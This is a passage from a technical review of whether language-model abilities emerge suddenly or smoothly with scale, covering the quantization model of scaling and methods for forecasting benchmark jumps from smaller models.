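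contribution of a direction ≈ slope of the loss along it × distance moved along it,

plus a correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the parameters move by 0.1, that direction lowers the loss by 0.2. Adding up the contributions gives a separate curve for each token and direction. Tokens with similar curves along a direction may depend on the same skill.

The researchers tried this on a nine-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions in the answer but did not isolate cases where the model had to carry a one. The new method produced a group in which 97% of the tokens were such cases. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method produced groups that shared a grammatical construction, such as a noun phrase that renames the noun before it. Some of these groups improved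 suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth.

That last result limits what the method can show about phases in ability. If the ordinary loss on a token falls smoothly, the model's predictions are improving smoothly, even if one component of the improvement is sudden. The carrying result is evidence that different mechanisms develop at different times, but someone using the model might not notice a change. Kangaslahti and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments cover only small models, because the method needs a lot of computation and very frequent checkpoints.

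Xia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from much larger models, reporting that everything they examined in OPT developed steadily during training, with no phase change. The size of the models makes this valuable evidence, but neighbouring checkpoints were on average at least eight billion training tokens apart. A change as short as the induction-head one, which took about 2.5 billion tokens, could have begun and ended between two checkpoints.

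Since Xia and colleagues also averaged over tasks, their result is mainly evidence against large changes late in training that affect many tasks at once. It has little bearing on the brief changes in single skills that Baherwani and colleagues found.

### How many sudden gains can make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* how sudden learning could produce the power law in pretraining loss. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of quanta, which are indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge that a model either has or lacks. They also suppose that models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a power law.

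In the simplest version, each prediction uses one quantum. The share of predictions that use the k-th most common is

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the total that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that the loss is a on predictions whose quantum the model has learned and b on the rest. After the model has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

Lₙ = a + (b − a) × (share of uses still unlearned) ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)).

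If α = 1, models use the kth most common skill in proportion to 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is 1.645, and the ten most common skills account for 1.550 of it. Once a model has learned those ten, the remaining 0.095, or 5.8% of uses, is still unlearned. After the 100 most common skills, about 0.6% remains. Learning ten times as many skills cuts the unlearned share to about a tenth, which is a power law. When the model learns the 11th skill, the loss on that skill drops all at once from b to a, but the unlearned share falls only from 5.8% to 5.3%. By the 101st skill, the drop in the unlearned share is too small to see on most plots.

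If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large can hold ten times as many skills. The loss then follows a power law in model size with exponent α. In the example, a tenfold increase in size would remove about 90% of the loss above the floor, much more than real models achieve. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, which implies skill frequencies roughly proportional to 1/k^1.083. The table compares the two cases.

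| Skills learned | Uses unlearned, 1/k² | Uses unlearned, 1/k^1.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 54% |

With the flatter distribution, even after a model had learned a million skills, about 30% of uses would require skills it hadn't learned. Much of what it still had to learn would be rare skills, and learning any one of them would barely change the average.

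The theory also explains why some test scores jump and others do not. A test should improve suddenly if it depends on one quantum, or on several with similar frequencies. If the frequencies differ widely, models will acquire the quanta at different sizes and the score will rise gradually.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a small network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The network learned each task fairly suddenly after a period without progress, but it learned different tasks at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency. The theory therefore works when the data has the structure it assumes.

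Results on real text are less clear. For some tokens, the loss in Pythia models dropped at one particular size. For most, it improved at several sizes, which the theory attributes to those tokens depending on several quanta. This explanation makes the theory hard to test, because enough hidden skills could produce almost any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything models learn is discrete probably their riskiest, and accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the sudden drops may have been noise.

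As a further check, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's parameters would have to change to predict each one better. Many groups shared a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that the size of the kth largest group is proportional to about 1/k^1.08, and the measured exponent was about 1.24. They put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't strongly support it.

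Findings on the order of learning are mixed. Xia and colleagues found that when the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model had stopped improving on a token after a tenth of its training, larger models had also stopped improving on it. This fits the idea that models of different sizes learn in the same order, though most of these tokens were easy ones such as prepositions and punctuation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. It proposes an alternative that seems to match published results better, in which models learn skills one after another, like falling dominoes. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn simple tasks before the tasks that combine them, so frequency alone may not determine the order.

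Researchers can find the theory useful without testing its central assumption. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for loss when training text is limited. The derivation assumes that both parameters and distinct text limit how many skills a model can learn. The paper treats the formula as a smooth interpolation, so a good fit would not show that the underlying skills are discrete.

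### From small models to large ones

Researchers can run experiments on small models that would cost too much on large ones. They can train hundreds of copies, remove individual attention heads, and build tasks whose solutions they already know. These experiments show that sudden learning can produce a smooth average, and that training only one model of each size can give a misleading curve. However, researchers cannot use them to determine how much of what large models learn is sudden, partly because the tasks they choose often leave little room for partial progress.

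The odd-or-even task is an extreme case. A network that has identified two of the three relevant bits still does no better than chance, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Its loss cannot improve gradually as it finds the bits one by one. On many real questions, however, partial knowledge helps. A model that knows only the century of a battle can give the correct year a higher probability than it would by guessing, and can improve further as it learns more about the period.

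In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the larger models acquired skills that only some of the smaller ones did. Large models may be more consistent in general, or the tasks may just have become easy for them. With a harder skill, models with hundreds of billions of parameters might also differ in whether they acquire it. To find out, a developer would have to train several such models near the size where the skill first appears. Even ten models would give only a rough estimate. If five acquired the skill, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

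Closely spaced checkpoints from a single large run would cost much less, because the developer has to train that model anyway. Researchers could use them to check whether the probability of the right answer jumped in that run, but would need runs with other seeds to learn whether it jumps at the same point each time, or at all.

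## Whether jumps can be forecast from smaller models

If an ability grows steadily before a test can detect it, a more sensitive measurement of small models should show when a large one will pass the test. Developers want such forecasts because large training runs are expensive. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) adds that policymakers need time to prepare for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

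Forecasters usually extend a trend in scores, which they can't do when the smaller models all score zero or all score at the level of guessing. Slice-and-Sandwich extends the scores on easy and hard questions separately. Researchers have also tried to tell such models apart by letting them attempt each problem many times, training them briefly on the task, or giving them hints.

### Many attempts at each problem

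A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost always score zero on a test that allows one attempt. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) measures such low success rates with a procedure called PassUntil. The evaluator samples answers until r of them have passed, notes the number of attempts K, and estimates the success rate, most simply as r/K. In principle this can detect any rate above zero, but the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average for the model above, and 100,000 for a model with a tenth of its success rate.

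To save computation, the researchers set r to 1 or 2, which makes r/K a poor estimate. With r = 1, the estimate averages 2.6 times the true rate when that rate is one in ten, and nine times the true rate when it is one in 10,000. A thousandfold improvement from one in 10,000 to one in ten would look about 280-fold, and a forecaster who extended the trend would underestimate the next model. Sampling until the second success and using 1/(K − 1) removes this bias.

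PassUntil only suits tests on which guessing scores zero, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Guessing also occasionally succeeds on some tests with written answers. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess in that range is right once in a thousand attempts on average. If a model truly solves a problem less often than that, most of the correct answers found by further sampling will be lucky guesses.

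Very low scores may not reflect a single ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. They ranked the models by average accuracy and again by the share of questions each model solved at least once in several attempts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the two rankings fell from 0.62 with five attempts to 0.05 with 50. Average accuracy favors a model that reliably solves a few questions, while the other measure favors one that occasionally solves many different questions. On the AIME math competition, the two rankings of another seven models agreed up to 50 attempts.

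OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from the results of smaller models. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the company fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate for models trained with up to a thousand times less compute, then extended it to GPT-4. OpenAI also noted that larger models could do worse on individual problems even though the overall trend was smooth.

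Some researchers who measure very small success rates are not convinced that abilities grow smoothly. According to Berti and colleagues, the PassUntil paper suggests that emergent behaviour arises when specialised circuits inside a model become active at certain scales.

### Training on the task

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* reports that finetuning systematically shifts the point at which an ability appears towards less capable models, and that the amount of finetuning data determines how far the point shifts.

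This gives a forecaster a trend to extend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores start to rise at 10^20 FLOP with 10,000 finetuning examples, at 10^20.5 with 1,000 and at 10^21 with 100. The forecaster can extend the trend to the ten or so examples that might fit in a prompt and predict a rise at 10^21.5 FLOP without training a model that large.

Finetuning could also work for multiple-choice tests, where PassUntil does not. But it changes the model's parameters, so it measures partly how easily the model learns the task and partly what the model can already do. Using it to forecast ordinary performance assumes that the two are correlated at every size. The forecast also requires some models that succeed after finetuning, because otherwise there is still no trend to extrapolate.

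### Hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues leave the models unchanged and make the test easier. They set a hint level H, with H = 0 for the original test, and use three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution but hides randomly chosen words. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of them.
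- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, and the method adds H times the teacher's logits to the model's own.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that models couldn't copy it. The main logit-mixing experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher, with the full solution in its prompt.

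On all the tests, accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without hints. More help also had much the same effect as more scale. The researchers combined the two in a single formula, the floored sigmoid law:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For Delphi, C is the logarithm of training compute to base 10. A and B are the upper and lower ends of an S-shaped curve, and F is a floor that accuracy does not go below. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ is the number of tenfold increases in compute that have the same effect as raising H by 1. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 4, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. A rise that occurs at 10²³ FLOP on the original test would then occur at 10²² with H = 0.5 and at 10²¹ with H = 1. The forecaster fits the formula to small models at every hint level, then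 sets H to zero and C to the value for the large model.

The floor builds a threshold into the formula. A successful forecast would show that a forecaster can locate this threshold using models that have not reached it, which is enough to contradict the part of Wei and colleagues' definition that calls emergent abilities unpredictable from smaller models. Because the formula already includes a threshold, the forecast would not prove that unhinted accuracy rises smoothly from the start.

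Some ways of making a test easier give no new information. If the evaluator gives the model the correct answer with probability H, a model whose accuracy without hints is a scores H + (1 − H)a. Two models with zero accuracy without hints therefore get identical scores at every hint level, so the forecaster cannot tell which is closer to solving the problems. A useful hint has to help the more capable model more, even when both models fail without it.

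### The forecast for GSM8K

The main test used the Delphi models, trained at 12 levels of compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, models trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved 0.5% to 2% of the GSM8K problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law, with logit mixing, to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. Its forecast for the 10²³ FLOP model, which used at least a thousand times as much compute, was within three percentage points of the true score of 25.9%.

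For comparison, an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast that was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when models up to 10²² FLOP were included. Fitted to only the three smallest models, the curve gave a forecast that was too high. Near-zero scores hardly constrain the curve, so small differences between them can push the forecast either way. In an extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family predicted that the largest would score close to 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts from the same two models was three points off.

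Hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across Delphi and four families of finished models, tested on GSM8K, AIME and HLE. This is the strongest evidence so far that small models can be used to predict when a large one will start to score above the floor, though for several reasons it is less conclusive than it looks.

The researchers kept the large models' scores out of each fit, but they chose the S-shaped formula after looking at how accuracy varied across whole families, including the largest models. A stricter test would be to publish a forecast before training the model.

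The median also relies on averaging masking and truncation forecasts. On Delphi, when the gap in compute was more than tenfold, masking alone forecast far too low a score and truncation alone far too high. Averaging largely cancelled these errors, but the method does not guarantee this on another test. Logit mixing did not need this averaging, and its error over nine sets of Delphi models was 3.3 points on average and 6.6 at worst.

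The average error of 3.3 points came from small models trained with three seeds each. With one seed at each level of compute, it was 10.2 points. Hints may therefore be much less accurate for developers who train only one model of each size. The largest Delphi model also had only one seed, so nobody knows how much chance affected its score of 25.9%.

Finally, hints need correct solutions, which a developer can get for school mathematics but not for unsolved research problems. Logit mixing also needs a suitable teacher. When van Adrichem and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5 with a teacher from the same family, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level, because the teacher more easily overrode their weaker preferences.

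### Extending accuracy directly

Some researchers skip the search for hidden progress and fit a curve to accuracy once it has started to rise. Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. With 20 training tokens per parameter, they found that accuracy Q followed

−log Q = A / C^α,

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored zero.

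Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived the same kind of curve for exact match from a smoothly falling loss, so this curve can also look like a jump.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points, or about a tenth of the score.

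These forecasts are little help in predicting when an ability will first appear, because Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. They report that the forecasts become reliable only above a certain compute level, which differs between tasks. A factor of 6.7 is also smaller than the gaps between neighbouring models on the 2022 MMLU curves, which were factors of 14 to 66.

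The results don't show that improvement follows one smooth law either. The researchers also tried a broken power law, the kind Caballero and colleagues proposed, with a single break. Its average error was 2.5 points, and it was more accurate than the simple law on six of the 12 benchmarks. Both curves forecast well over such a short distance, so their accuracy gives little reason to choose between them.

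### Forecasting through the loss

A common alternative first predicts a loss from training compute, then converts that loss to accuracy. This can help because the loss changes while accuracy is still at its floor. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison, however, two versions of this method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct law. They attribute the larger errors to mistakes in the first step, which the second step magnifies. Elsewhere they report an average error of 2.0 points for the direct law, and they do not explain the difference.

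The two-step method did not solve the original problem on Delphi. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the loss on written GSM8K solutions, which fell with scale, and fitted both steps to small models only. Almost all of these models scored near zero, so the second step, which predicts accuracy from loss, gave a nearly flat line. The forecast for the largest model was off by 16 to 24 points.

Will Held, who introduced Delphi, had filled in the upper part of the curve by adding stronger models from other developers to the second step. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger models to add. When van Adrichem and colleagues used Held's method with only the smallest Delphi models in the first step, the forecasts were still poor. The largest model is near the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in predicted loss becomes a large error in predicted accuracy.

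Even when loss falls smoothly, predicting a jump requires knowing the loss at which it occurs, and models that have not reached that loss do not show what it is.

### How often the curves fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that task scores usually did not follow a predictable law, even when the pretraining text and the text for measuring loss stayed the same. Scores on some tasks fell and rose, others followed no trend, and others jumped. A law that held in one experimental set-up could also fail in another. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, put the share of tasks that scaled reliably in that study as low as 39%.

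That figure is compatible with Krajewski and colleagues' low errors, because they used popular benchmarks, one training recipe and only models that had already risen above chance. But when they trained models on a different collection of web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, while eight other benchmarks still followed the law. A forecaster can expect accurate predictions over small increases in scale on a task that has begun to improve smoothly, but cannot assume that other tasks will behave the same way.

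The sceptical result is also limited, since it comes from models trained for two earlier studies. The paper's conclusion applies only to current practice, and better measurement could overcome some of the difficulties, according to the paper.

One such improvement may be better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each scale, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

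Small models need more tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At four million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At these rates, the larger model has a 73% chance of getting that close in four random tries, while the smaller one needs 16 tries for the same chance. Researchers who make the same few tries at every size will therefore tend to underrate small models, which could make improvement with size look steeper than it is. Lourie and colleagues did not test whether this accounts for any jumps in task scores.

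Even well-tuned small models do not support forecasts far beyond their own size. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law for pretraining loss several times, each time using 128 runs at each of four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, because each gave a different estimate of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Forecasts of task scores probably have the same problem, since pretraining loss is the most regular quantity in the field.

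### Forecasts from the start of a run

Other recent methods use the early part of a model's own training to forecast the rest. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give the model a solution written by an expert and measure how well its predictions match each token, since a model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the next step of a good solution. They might count how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable, giving rare tokens more or less weight.

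One study built 80 new measures for forecasting test scores and tried them on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with many public checkpoints. For ten multiple-choice tests, it fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and used them to forecast the scores at 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with the new measures, 5.9 with the loss on web text and 5.5 with the amount of training alone. The new measures had the lowest error on only five of the ten tests. On one of the others, they were off by 6.9 points, while the amount of training alone gave an almost exact forecast.

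Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on 144 training runs of small models to forecast task scores. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the scores for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve based on average loss, even though that curve used the true future loss. The network also estimates its uncertainty, which few of the other methods do. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

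But an average error of two points can hide a missed jump. If a score stays at chance for most of a run, a forecast of no change will be nearly right at most checkpoints and badly wrong at the few after the jump. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training data gave an error of only 3.9 points, so there was little variation to forecast.

The methods start from different information, so their errors are not directly comparable.

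| Method | Data used | Distance forecast | Error in points | Error of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints with logit mixing (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Smaller models, near zero without hints | 1,000 times the compute | Under 3, one forecast | 13, S-shaped curve |
| Direct law (Krajewski and colleagues) | Smaller models, already above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0, average | 2.5, broken power law |
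| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Start of the same run | About 18 times the training | 2.4, average | 5.5, amount of training |
| Neural network (Hu and colleagues) | First fifth of the same run, plus other runs | Up to 5 times the training | 2.0, average | 3.6, S-shaped curve |

Only the first row concerns an ability that the smaller models barely showed. The last two rows help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but do not test whether results from small models predict what a larger one will do. Patel and colleagues say they do not know whether their curves hold across model sizes.

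### The frontier in 2026

The newest commercial models seem to offer a test at much larger scale, but their progress looks sudden or steady depending on the measure. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in September on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive environments that people can solve without training. Both scores used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. Over a longer period, the research organisation Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen at a nearly steady 14 to 16 points a year.

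These results are compatible because a composite index, like pretraining loss, can improve smoothly while its components jump at different times. A smooth trend in the index therefore can't be used to predict when a model will master a particular test.

Neither record shows the effect of size. A model from Anthropic had the best score in March and a model from OpenAI had the best in September, so the two differed in training data, design and much else. Even successive models from one company usually differ in their training after pretraining, as well as in scale. A different harness can also raise a score without any change in the model's size. On the day OpenAI's model scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing long inputs.

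Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026 to measure how much scores can vary for the same amount of pretraining compute. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceeded, which shows roughly what the best training methods of the time could achieve.

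On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to models from one period also described the next period's models well. It did not on difficult mathematics problems, because newer models kept exceeding what earlier ones had achieved with the same pretraining compute. Successive models could therefore improve quickly at mathematics without any increase in scale. Comparing models before post-training does not solve this forecasting problem, because models with more pretraining compute often scored lower than those with less.

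To isolate the effect of size, a developer has to train a series of models on the same text by the same method, as with Delphi. But Delphi's largest model used 10²³ FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the compute used to train PaLM in 2022. The most successful use of smaller models to forecast a jump was therefore at a scale that the leading developers passed years ago.
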